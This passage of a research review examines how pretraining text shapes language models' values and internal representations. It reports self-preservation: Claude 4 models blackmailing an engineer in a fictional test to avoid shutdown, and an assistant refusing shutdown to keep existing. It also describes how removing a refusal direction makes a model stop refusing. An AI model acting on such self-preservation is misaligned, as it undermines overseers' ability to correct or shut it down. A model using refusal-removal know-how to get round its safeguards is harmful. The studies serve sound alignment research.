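Li et al. and Tice et al. also post-trained their models, so three separate experiments can test the prediction that post-training removes differences. The table gives each altered model's result, followed in brackets by the result for the model trained on the usual text. Preference training shows a model pairs of responses and makes it more likely to give the better one in each pair.

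| Change to the pretraining text | Measure | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% 4chan, then example conversations | Toxicity score | 49.5 (41.4) | 37.6 (39.3) |
| 10% 4chan, then preference training | Toxicity score | 49.5 (41.4) | 27.5 (38.9) |
| Documents about well-behaved AI | Misaligned choices (%) | 9 (45) | 9 (34) |
| First-person comments | Choices that follow the constitution (%) | 52.1 (49.3) | 66.7 (55.2) |

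The prediction comes closest to holding when training on 4chan is followed by example conversations, where the gap shrank from 8.1 points to 1.7 and changed direction. With preference training, the gap also changed direction but grew to 11.4 points. The effect of the documents about AI fell from 36 points to 25, although an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest also improved the later figures. Post-training clearly has a large influence, but it doesn't simply erase the effects of earlier training.

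Post-training can even reverse a source's harmful effect. After post-training, the model with added documents about badly behaved AI chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that, as with 4chan data, a model with a clear concept of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. The evidence is tentative because there was only one seed per model, but it means that developers can't judge a source by how the base model behaves.

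The experiments gave different results on when the text has to appear. Tice and colleagues found that adding their documents only in the last 1% of base model training worked nearly as well as including them throughout, with misalignment rates after post-training of 15.2% and 13.2% respectively. In one version, Minder and colleagues added their comments only near the end, and this had no benefit on the dilemmas about risky behaviour. The documents about AI describe situations much like the test, while the comments are about ordinary web pages, so the comments may need more time to affect behaviour in such different situations. The size of the experiment also mattered. Including the comments throughout improved the risk score by 2.2 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, compared with 18.2 points for the larger model.

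Further training can weaken these effects. Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material unrelated to values. All of the models then followed the constitution less well, though those that had seen the comments from the start still followed it better than the others. Every model also became much less resistant to harmful requests, with the success rate for plain ones rising from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 5% of the earlier safety examples prevented most of the damage.

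### Traits from early in pretraining

Evidence from inside a model also suggests that post-training adjusts traits that are already there. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tracked evil, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), impoliteness and humour through the training of OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers saved copies along the way.

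For each saved copy, the researchers collected text that expressed the trait and text that expressed its opposite. They averaged the model's internal activity over each set, giving $\bar h^{+}$ and $\bar h^{-}$, and took the difference:

$$v=\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}$$

If $v$ represents the trait, adding a multiple of it to the model's activity should make the model express the trait more. This worked after only 0.22% of pretraining, about as early as the model could write text coherent enough for the method. Adding the evil direction reached its full effect after around 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Directions from copies of the model saved early in pretraining still worked on the finished assistant, even though the earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions (1 would mean the same direction).

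Post-training then changed how strongly the model responded to these directions. Its response to the impolite direction weakened after training on example conversations, which are mostly polite, but its responses to the evil and sycophantic directions weakened only after preference training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a similar overall pattern in Apertus, a multilingual model with a different corpus.

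This supports the view that post-training selects and suppresses traits more than it creates them. It doesn't show which text the traits came from, because the researchers did not remove anything from either corpus. Rudeness and flattery are so common in writing that a model trained without Reddit would probably still represent them. A direction for a trait is also weak evidence of how the model tends to behave, since a model can represent evil without acting on it.

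### How far the effects spread

Most of these experiments test a model on short questions with a few fixed answers, and an effect on such questions may not carry over to the work that assistants do. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests whether it does. OpenAI trained one of its own models on Tice and colleagues' documents about badly behaved AI, late in pretraining. The model behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents, but this tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning. In more realistic tests, which used conversations and agent tasks, the documents did not make the model behave worse, and it made no substantial difference whether they described good or bad behaviour.

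Tice and colleagues' post-training did not include training for reasoning, which is now standard for leading models. OpenAI's results are the most direct evidence for the argument that post-training overrides pretraining, although OpenAI presents them as early and they concern only one model.

Anthropic's experience with Claude suggests the opposite. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They concluded that post-training had given the models little guidance for this situation, because nearly all of its examples of good behaviour were plain conversations, while the scenario had the models working as agents with tools. The models therefore treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go.

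Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often in a related scenario when the AI system had a name other than Claude, which suggests that part of its good behaviour was tied to the Claude character rather than to the model itself. The researchers also trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AI systems. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards.

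These results don't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's. Anthropic's documents described a named character with explicit values, which later training reinforced, while OpenAI's were about AI systems in general. Minder and colleagues similarly found that a persona has to be tied to the assistant before it has much effect. The two companies also used different models and tests, so attributing the different results to the documents remains a guess.

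If a model falls back on its pretraining in situations its post-training didn't cover, the influence of a source like Reddit should be easiest to see in unusual situations and hardest to see in ordinary chat. Kutasov and colleagues found that trying to close these gaps one at a time can give misleading results. Training on scenarios similar to the test cut misbehaviour on the test to about 1%, but did not improve the model's results in broader audits. Training on conversations in which the model advises a user on an ethical dilemma did as well on the test and better in the audits, with only 3 million tokens compared with 85 million for the scenarios. Most of the benefit came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution as closely as possible.

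## Whether models trained on different text form the same internal concepts

Two models can behave differently and still represent the world in much the same way. A model trained on Wikipedia and one trained on Reddit might write in different styles but both encode cats as similar to dogs and unlike rivers. The choice of corpus would then affect a model's tone or factual knowledge more than its concepts.

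### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks trained on different data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". They named the hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Their argument has four steps:

1. Every dataset is a view of one world. A photograph and its caption come from the same scene, and a Wikipedia article and a Reddit thread about a flood come from the same flood.
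2. A model that does many tasks well has to represent the structure of that world. Few representations work for many tasks at once, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possibilities.
3. Larger models are more likely to find these representations. Neural networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the possibilities further.
4. As models improve, their representations therefore become more alike, even if their training data differs.

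This is almost the opposite of Betker's view that a model is its dataset.

Huh and colleagues prove a version of the claim for an idealized world made of separate events, where each kind of data records every event without loss or ambiguity. Their model learns which observations occur close together. Its best representation $f$ turns observations $a$ and $b$ into vectors whose inner product is

$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c$$

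The fraction compares how often $a$ and $b$ occur together with how often they would by chance, and $c$ is a constant. Lossless records preserve these probabilities, so a model trained on images and one trained on text learn the same similarities.

Wikipedia and Reddit don't meet this condition. Suppose "landlord" and "deposit" occur together 8 times as often as chance on Reddit, but only twice as often as chance in Wikipedia. The logarithm of that ratio is then 3 bits for Reddit and 1 bit for Wikipedia, and more training can't close the gap. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects to the same assumption, that every kind of data is a one-to-one record of the world.

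Huh and colleagues accept this limit and suggest that two representations can align only as far as their data contains the same information. In a small test, language models' representations of captions matched vision models' representations of the pictures more closely when the captions were more detailed.

For their main evidence, the researchers also compared language models with vision models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more it agreed with vision models about which items were similar. However, the agreement reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers leave open whether that is a lot.

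### Measuring similarity between models

To compare two models' internal activity, researchers give both models the same inputs and compare how the resulting vectors relate to one another within each model. They can't compare the vectors number by number because the models may have different numbers of dimensions, and the fifth dimension in one has no particular connection to the fifth in the other.

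One measure is neighbour overlap. For each input, it takes the $k$ nearest other inputs in each model and calculates what fraction the two lists have in common, then averages over inputs. Another is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which uses the similarities between all pairs of inputs. If $X$ and $Y$ contain the two models' vectors for the same inputs, one per row, with the average vector subtracted, then

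$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two sets of vectors have the same arrangement, apart from rotation and overall scale.

For a small example, suppose that two models each represent a word by a single number:

| Word | Model A | Model B |
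|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 1 |
| river | 10 | 20 |
| lake | 11 | 21 |
| rent | 20 | 10 |
| landlord | 21 | 11 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so neighbour overlap with $k=1$ is 1. With one number per word, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation, which is 0.25 here. The pairs are the same in both models, but the models differ in whether the animal words are closer to the water words or to the housing words.

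Huh and colleagues used the 10 nearest neighbours among 1,024 picture-caption pairs. Chance alone would give an overlap of about 0.01 (10/1,023). Their score of 0.16 is about 16 times that, but it means that fewer than two of the ten neighbours match on average.

### The dispute over what converges

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that raw similarity scores make large models look more alike than they are. Even unrelated random representations have a CKA above zero, and it rises with the number of dimensions, which is usually higher in larger models. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so deeper models, which have more pairs of layers, have more chances of a high score.

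To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model so that captions no longer match their pictures. They do this many times, record the highest score each time, and set a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, an observed score $s$ becomes

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but find little evidence that the models' overall arrangements converge. Models A and B in the example agree in this way.

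You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore designed a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. In the six-word example, each model's tree has five links, and the two trees share three.

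After the same calibration, tree overlap generally rose with model capability, as neighbour overlap did. When You and colleagues also required the distances to match, the trend weakened for both measures. They conclude that models converge on which items are related, locally and globally, but much less on how far apart the items are. However, their stricter settings penalise even small differences heavily. A 1% difference in distance reduces a shared link's weight by almost two thirds at the middle setting and to practically zero at the strictest.

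A month later, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) questioned both results. A minimum spanning tree always links each point to its nearest neighbour. In the paper's pairs of vision and language models, about 88% of the shared links were of this kind. All three shared links in the six-word example are too. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap with $k=1$. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but the paper did not establish a trend with model size.

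Their objection to the calibration concerns the highest score over layers. The threshold follows the largest chance score of any pair of layers, even if the models agree most in a different pair. If that chance score grows with model size as fast as the real score does, calibration can remove a real trend. This is how closely CKA with vision models followed language model size in four families, as a rank correlation from −1 to 1:

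| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues chose the middle or last layer in advance, the calibrated trend kept the same direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence "remains open", which seems right. The reversal for LLaMA-1 is striking, but it is based on only three model sizes and could easily be due to chance.

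Even the result for neighbour overlap can depend on trimming extreme values before comparing vectors, as Huh and colleagues do. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, the trend in neighbour overlap went from 0.84 to −0.92.

A further problem is that models can be similar before they have learned anything. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA between the trained models was 0.612, but it was 0.864 between untrained versions with random parameters. Neighbour overlap was also higher before training (0.592) than after (0.435). Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared architecture and that training makes them less similar.

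The trained models' score depends heavily on the layer, however. CKA was 0.875 in the layers before a model's activity indicated whether it would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the later ones. The untrained models have no concepts yet, so their activity probably reflects surface properties of the input, such as which tokens it contains, and this may be why they are similar. Training could replace this shallow similarity with a smaller similarity in how the models represent meaning.

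A single similarity score can't separate the two kinds of agreement. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the reported alignment may come from spurious correlations, and suggests judging representations partly by the tasks they serve.

### Models trained on separate text

None of these comparisons tests Wikipedia against Reddit. They mostly use released models, whose training data overlaps heavily. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* that GPT, Llama and PaLM models all trained on Common Crawl, Wikipedia and books. Two such models could have similar concepts because they learned from the same pages, even if the hypothesis about a shared reality is wrong.

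Li and colleagues tested the effect of overlap in training text using pairs of small language models with the same design. They divided a corpus, either Shakespeare or simple children's stories, into 80 blocks and varied the share of text that the two models had in common from 0% to 100%. The more text the models shared, the higher their CKA, both on text like their training data and on Wikipedia articles, which neither model had trained on.

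Even when their training texts did not overlap, both models learned from the same kind of writing. A second experiment is closer to comparing Wikipedia with Reddit, because it varied how many whole corpora the models shared, including stories, computer code, textbooks and Wikipedia articles. Similarity again rose with the number of shared corpora.

These experiments are good evidence that representations in small models depend on training text. The models in each pair had the same design, so differences in size didn't affect the comparison. But the experiments don't refute Huh and colleagues' claim, which is about what happens as models become more capable. Li and colleagues also note that researchers haven't agreed on what CKA score counts as strong similarity, so a rising score doesn't show how different the models trained on separate corpora were.

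Some older results suggest that models trained on separate data have a lot in common. Huh and colleagues describe an experiment that joined the early layers of a vision model trained on one set of photographs to the later layers of a model trained on another set, with a simple learned layer between them. The combined model still worked well. In another experiment, an encoder trained on English text worked with a decoder trained on French. The parts must have represented their inputs in compatible ways, although they could do so without every concept matching.

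How often a concept appears in the training text probably also affects how similarly models represent it. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) found that representations of common English words are more similar across language models and text-embedding models (which turn passages into vectors for search and comparison) than representations of rare words are. Their results suggest that the noise in a word's representation is proportional to $1/\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is the word's frequency. A word 100 times rarer would then have 10 times as much noise.

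Bangachev and colleagues also suggest why an item can have the same neighbours in different models even when the overall arrangement differs. In their account, each item has a few attributes, and a model's vector for the item is roughly a sum of one direction per attribute. Items that share many attributes end up close together in every good model. But each model has its own directions for the attributes and gives them different strengths, so distances between less related items can differ.

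If this is right, a Wikipedia model and a Reddit model should largely agree about the neighbours of "river" or "money", which are common in both sources. They should agree less about a minor dynasty or a piece of gaming slang, because one of the models has seen few examples. This is an extrapolation, since Bangachev and colleagues didn't vary the corpus, but it fits the experiments with 4chan, in which models trained on more toxic text developed internal components that recognized toxicity better.

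Shi and colleagues increased the number of test images from 256 to 16,384 while still comparing each image's ten nearest neighbours, which made those neighbours much closer matches. The typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but the overlap between Pythia models trained on the same text with different seeds hardly changed. Models trained on the same text therefore seem to make the same distinctions, even fine ones, though the vision and language models differ in much more than their data.

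A direct test would train several models on each source with different seeds. Let $s_{WW}$ be the average similarity between two Wikipedia models, $s_{RR}$ between two Reddit models, and $s_{WR}$ between one of each. The effect of the source is then

$$\Delta=\tfrac12\,(s_{WW}+s_{RR})-s_{WR}$$

If $\Delta$ is near zero, changing the source makes no more difference than changing the seed. The test inputs should come from both sources, because two models could represent encyclopedia sentences similarly but jokes differently.

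### Sparse autoencoders and the text they learn from

Similarity scores don't identify which concepts two models share. To look for individual concepts, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the internal activity of another model. They run text through the finished model and record its activity $h$ at one layer. The autoencoder learns to rebuild this activity from a long list of directions $d_i$:

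$$h\approx b+\sum_i a_i\,d_i$$

Here $b$ is a fixed offset, and nearly all of the strengths $a_i$ are zero for any given token. Researchers call each direction a feature and interpret it by reading the passages where its strength is high. One feature might respond to percentage signs, and another to adverbs such as "often".

The autoencoder is trained on its own corpus, which can differ from the model's, so the model may have a concept even if the autoencoder has no feature for it.

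Researchers studied refusal in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small assistant, by training two autoencoders on the activity of the same layer. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, one from The Pile and the other from conversations with chatbots. They already knew the direction they were looking for, which is the difference between the model's average activity on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction from the activity makes the model refuse much less often.

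The Pile autoencoder needed more than 32 features to approximate the refusal direction better than one feature of the chat autoencoder did. Removing that one feature stopped refusals slightly more effectively than removing the original direction. Both autoencoders were applied to the same model, so the difference came from the text used to train them. Harmful instructions are presumably rare in The Pile, and an autoencoder with a limited number of features benefits little from using one on something rare.

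The text mattered more than the choice of model. An autoencoder trained on the base model's activity on chat text reconstructed the assistant's refusal direction better than one trained on the assistant's own activity on text from The Pile. The experiment covered only one small model, with one autoencoder for each combination of model and text.

Features can also differ when the text stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the random seed. They matched the features one to one and counted a match as shared if the directions that detect the feature and the directions that rebuild the model's activity each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared for a 131,000-feature autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for a smaller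 one on Pythia 160M.

Many of the unshared features still made sense, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Even among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Overlap was higher with longer training and lower in larger autoencoders, and an older type of autoencoder was more stable.

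Changing the training text seems to affect an autoencoder's features more than changing the seed does. In tests that used a looser way of matching features on the smallest GPT-2 model, autoencoders with different seeds shared 55% to 83% of their features, while those trained on different corpora shared only 6% to 29%. The lowest figure came from comparing an autoencoder trained on children's stories with one trained on a general web corpus.

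More text makes features easier to reproduce. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on 5 million to 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. For one type of autoencoder on Google's Gemma 2 2B, these are the shares of features with a match, in percent:

| Training tokens | Same counterpart by both directions | Also passes the 0.7 threshold |
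|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6 | 2.2 |
| 25 million | 80.2 | 16.9 |
| 50 million | 83.5 | 28.9 |

The autoencoders trained on less text rebuilt the model's activity nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million tokens. Two autoencoders can therefore each capture most of the activity without finding the same features. Features that match only in the looser sense can also respond to very different text. In one moderately similar pair, one feature responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

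Other work that Ghosh and colleagues review helps to explain this. Features that change with the seed tend to lie in small groups of dimensions that stay the same from run to run. Suppose one autoencoder has four features along the axes of a four-dimensional space, and another has these four:

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

Both sets can describe any point in the space. But each feature in one set has a cosine similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 with every feature in the other, so the two sets share no features under the 0.7 rule.

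Two autoencoders for the same model can share only 30% of their features, so the same overlap between autoencoders for a Wikipedia model and a Reddit model would not show that the models have mostly different concepts. For a fair comparison, researchers would train the autoencoders for both models on the same text, repeat this with several seeds, and check whether autoencoders for different models share fewer features than autoencoders for the same model. Researchers can avoid the effect of the autoencoder's seed by calculating a direction from labelled examples instead, as in the work on persona directions, but then they find only the concepts they look for.

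## Why it is hard to trace a model's property back to its data

Researchers usually study the effect of training text by changing the text and then measuring the model. Tracing a property to its source means starting with the model and working back to the text. Suppose a finished chatbot gives blunt relationship advice, and somebody wants to know whether it learned this from Reddit. Training data attribution methods estimate how much particular training texts contributed to a behaviour like this. Retraining a large model once for every text in its corpus would take too much computation. The claim that the advice "came from Reddit" is also ambiguous, and somebody has to specify what it means before any method can test it.

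### Four meanings of "it came from Reddit"

The claim could mean any of these:

- removal: without Reddit, the model would not behave this way
- addition: Reddit would produce the behaviour without help from another source
- share: Reddit deserves a certain fraction of the credit
- match: similar text occurs on Reddit

Suppose a Wikipedia article ($W$) gives the length of a minor river, and a Reddit user copies the sentence into a comment ($R$). The model learns English from the rest of the corpus, which never mentions the river. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if a model trained on the rest of the corpus plus the sources in $S$ can correctly state the river's length, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that either source is enough, so $v(\varnothing)=0$ and $v(W)=v(R)=v(W,R)=1$.

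Removing only Reddit or only Wikipedia doesn't change $v$, because the other source still contains the fact. Each source therefore gets a credit of 0, although the model can't have learned the fact anywhere else. Adding either source to a corpus that has neither raises $v$ from 0 to 1, so by this measure each source gets a credit of 1, and the credits for a single fact add up to 2.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a way of dividing credit so that the shares add up to the total effect. It adds the sources one at a time, credits each with the change it makes on arrival, and averages over every possible order. For $n$ sources, source $i$ gets

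$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all sources. If Wikipedia arrives first, it gets 1 and Reddit gets 0. If Reddit arrives first, the credits are reversed. The average is one half each.

Now suppose the model must see the length twice to learn it, so it needs both copies. Removing either source stops the model from learning the length, so each source gets a credit of 1, for a total of 2. Adding only one source doesn't teach the model the length.

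| Meaning | Either copy is enough | Both copies are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Removal (credit for each source) | 0 | 1 |
| Addition (credit for each source) | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value (credit for each source) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Matching sentence in each source | yes | yes |

The Shapley value is the same in both columns, so it wouldn't help a developer decide whether to drop Reddit. The model would lose nothing in one case, but in the other it would lose the river's length. A search for matching text doesn't distinguish the cases either. It would find both copies even if the model had learned the length from a third site that worded it differently.

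The Shapley value also depends on how one counts contributors. Suppose 19 Reddit users copied the sentence and any one copy is enough. If Wikipedia and Reddit are the two contributors, each gets half of the credit. If every document is a contributor, each of the 20 gets 1/20, so Reddit gets 95% in total. The model and the corpus are the same in both cases, and nothing about the model favours either answer.

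Computing the value exactly requires training $2^n$ models, one for every combination of the $n$ sources. For the nine groups of sources that Longpre and colleagues removed from The Pile, that would be 512 models, whereas leaving out one group at a time takes only ten.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between removing a document, slightly changing its weight, and replacing the whole mixture. An estimate of the effect of one doesn't automatically apply to the others. Much of the trouble with attribution methods comes from treating the computed effect of a slight change in weight as the effect of removal.

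### Passages that survive their own removal

Real corpora contain a lot of redundancy like the river sentence's. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, looked for 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word from the first 25 tokens. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still finish about 40% of the passages.

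Some of these passages had near-duplicates that the exact search had missed. Others followed a simple pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen the passage. When the researchers also deleted text that partly matched, the model could still complete only about 1% of the passages. In a replication with a small OLMo 2 model, described in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), many of the memorized passages were software licences and other boilerplate, which tends to recur in slightly different versions.

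So deleting a text and finding no change is weak evidence that the model didn't learn from it. The experiments that removed the documents about a fact from OLMo 2's training data had the same problem, because the model could often still state the fact.

### How influence functions work

An influence function estimates the effect of one document from a single trained model, without retraining. The method comes from statistics, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made it work on models with up to 52 billion parameters. The classical derivation has five steps:

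1. Treat training as finding the parameters $\theta^\star$ that minimize the average loss over $N$ documents, $J(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$.
2. Give one document $z_m$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters move to $\theta(\epsilon)$, where the slope of the new total is zero: $\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta(\epsilon))=0$.
3. Differentiate this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon$ to 0. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $J$ (the Hessian), which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, the parameters start to move at the rate $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star)$.
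4. Choose a quantity $f$ that depends on the parameters, such as the log-probability of an answer. By the chain rule, the document's influence on it is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)=-\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star)$$

5. Multiply by $1/N$ to predict the effect of adding a copy of the document, or by $-1/N$ to predict the effect of removing it.

A document has a large influence if training on it pushes the parameters in a direction that also changes $f$.

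A model with one parameter shows where the estimate goes wrong. Its four "documents" are the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its loss is $\frac12(z-\theta)^2$. The best parameter is the average, 5, and $H$ is 1. The influence of the 8 on the parameter is $-(5-8)=3$, so the formula predicts that removing it will change the parameter by $-3/4$. The true change is $-1$, because the average of 2, 4 and 6 is 4. If both the 6 and the 8 are removed, the separate predictions add up to $-1$, but the true change is $-2$.

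In a training set of hundreds of millions of documents, this error becomes negligible for any single document. It can still be large for a whole source, because removing all of Reddit may not be a small change.

### Shortcuts for large models

Language models don't meet the assumptions of the derivation. Developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, and many sets of parameters can fit the data equally well, so $H$ may have no inverse. Grosse and colleagues replace $H$ with $G+\lambda I$, where $G$ approximates $H$ but never has negative curvature, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number. Adding $\lambda I$ guarantees an inverse.

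As a result, the formula now predicts how the model would respond to extra weight on a document if a penalty kept the model close to its current parameters and predictions. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against this constrained response rather than against retraining, and they warn that influence functions have matched retraining poorly in neural networks. They expect the method to miss changes that reorganize a model's internal workings during training.

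The matrix is also far too big to compute. It has one row and one column per parameter, so a model with 52 billion parameters would need about $2.7\times10^{21}$ entries. The researchers used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the matrix from two much smaller matrices. They also left out the parameters of the attention layers and searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus. Some of the outputs they studied came from a post-trained assistant, but they calculated influence only for the pretrained model.

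Even with these shortcuts, ranking every document in a corpus for one question takes about as much computation as pretraining the model, because each document needs its own gradient. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) gives this estimate and therefore uses a sample of the corpus.

### What influence functions found

Grosse and colleagues found that influence is spread over many passages, although a few have much more than the rest. This suggests that a typical output isn't copied from a handful of documents.

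Influential passages were also more abstractly related to the output in larger models. In one test, an assistant declined to consent to being shut down and wrote that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages only shared words with the output, such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a science fiction scene in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. If that is right, searching for similar wording will miss more of the influential passages as models grow.

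Ruis and colleagues compared the influence of pretraining data on factual recall and reasoning in two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents (2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on the model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths problems. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions, but for only 7.4% of the maths problems. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

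The documents that influenced answers to maths questions mostly showed how to do a calculation. For example, those for questions about the slope of a line included code that computes a slope. A document that helped with one maths question tended to help with others of the same type, which wasn't true of most factual questions.

The most influential sources also differed, with Wikipedia and trivia ranking high for facts, and maths, code, scientific papers and Stack Exchange ranking high for reasoning. Stack Exchange appeared near the top of the rankings about ten times as often as its share of the data would predict. Wikipedia's contribution to even one model may therefore have no single value, because it depends on what the model is asked.

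Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their sample of 5 million documents is a weakness, because the models might reason using rare documents that it didn't include. They think this is unlikely, partly because the sample did contain answers to many of the maths steps, but those answers weren't influential. I find that fairly convincing for simple arithmetic, but it's less clear that it applies to harder reasoning.

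*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) instead searched a complete corpus, the 365 million passages of C4. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4 and compared their influence method, TrackStar, with an ordinary keyword search. For about 5,400 facts, each method picked ten passages per fact, and the researchers checked whether any of the ten supported it. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

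| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten (%) | Average rise in the answer's probability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 84.5 | 0.83 |
| TrackStar | 51.5 | 2.11 |

The text that most influences a model's prediction of a fact often doesn't state that fact. For a question about which country the Munich Symphony Orchestra came from, the passage TrackStar ranked highest was a credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. Other influential passages mentioned only a person's first name, which may help a model guess a nationality. Some were noise, such as a podcast announcement for a question about Cadillac.

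However, one more training step at the end is a limited test. The model may have already learned a well-known fact so firmly that another passage stating it changes little, even if similar passages originally taught the model that fact. Influence and factual support did agree more closely in larger models and later in training.

### Scores that don't predict real changes

Researchers can check an influence score by removing the high-scoring text, training the model again, and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Such checks have given mixed results at best. Ruis and colleagues found that removing influential examples from a model's fine-tuning data (the text for a short stage of further training) hurt accuracy more than removing random ones, but other researchers have had less success.

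Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned assistants on small sets of examples that included 20 harmful ones. Adding these made Llama 2 follow about 90% of harmful requests, compared with 0.5% after harmless examples alone, so the harmful examples were clearly the cause. But when they made up 8% of the set, three influence methods ranked a harmful example as the most influential no more than 7.3% of the time. Looking for examples with similar internal activity worked 97.7% of the time.

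None of the three methods was EK-FAC, so this isn't direct evidence against the results of Grosse and colleagues. The harmful examples were also easy to find by similarity here, because they looked so much like the harmful answers. In the C4 experiment, passages chosen by keyword similarity had much less effect on the model than those chosen by TrackStar.

A more recent study suggests that influence scores can be informative without predicting what deletion does. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and measured how often the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, then either deleted them, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses. Deleting and doubling had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction.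 Rewriting the responses changed the behaviour as intended, and by more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did.

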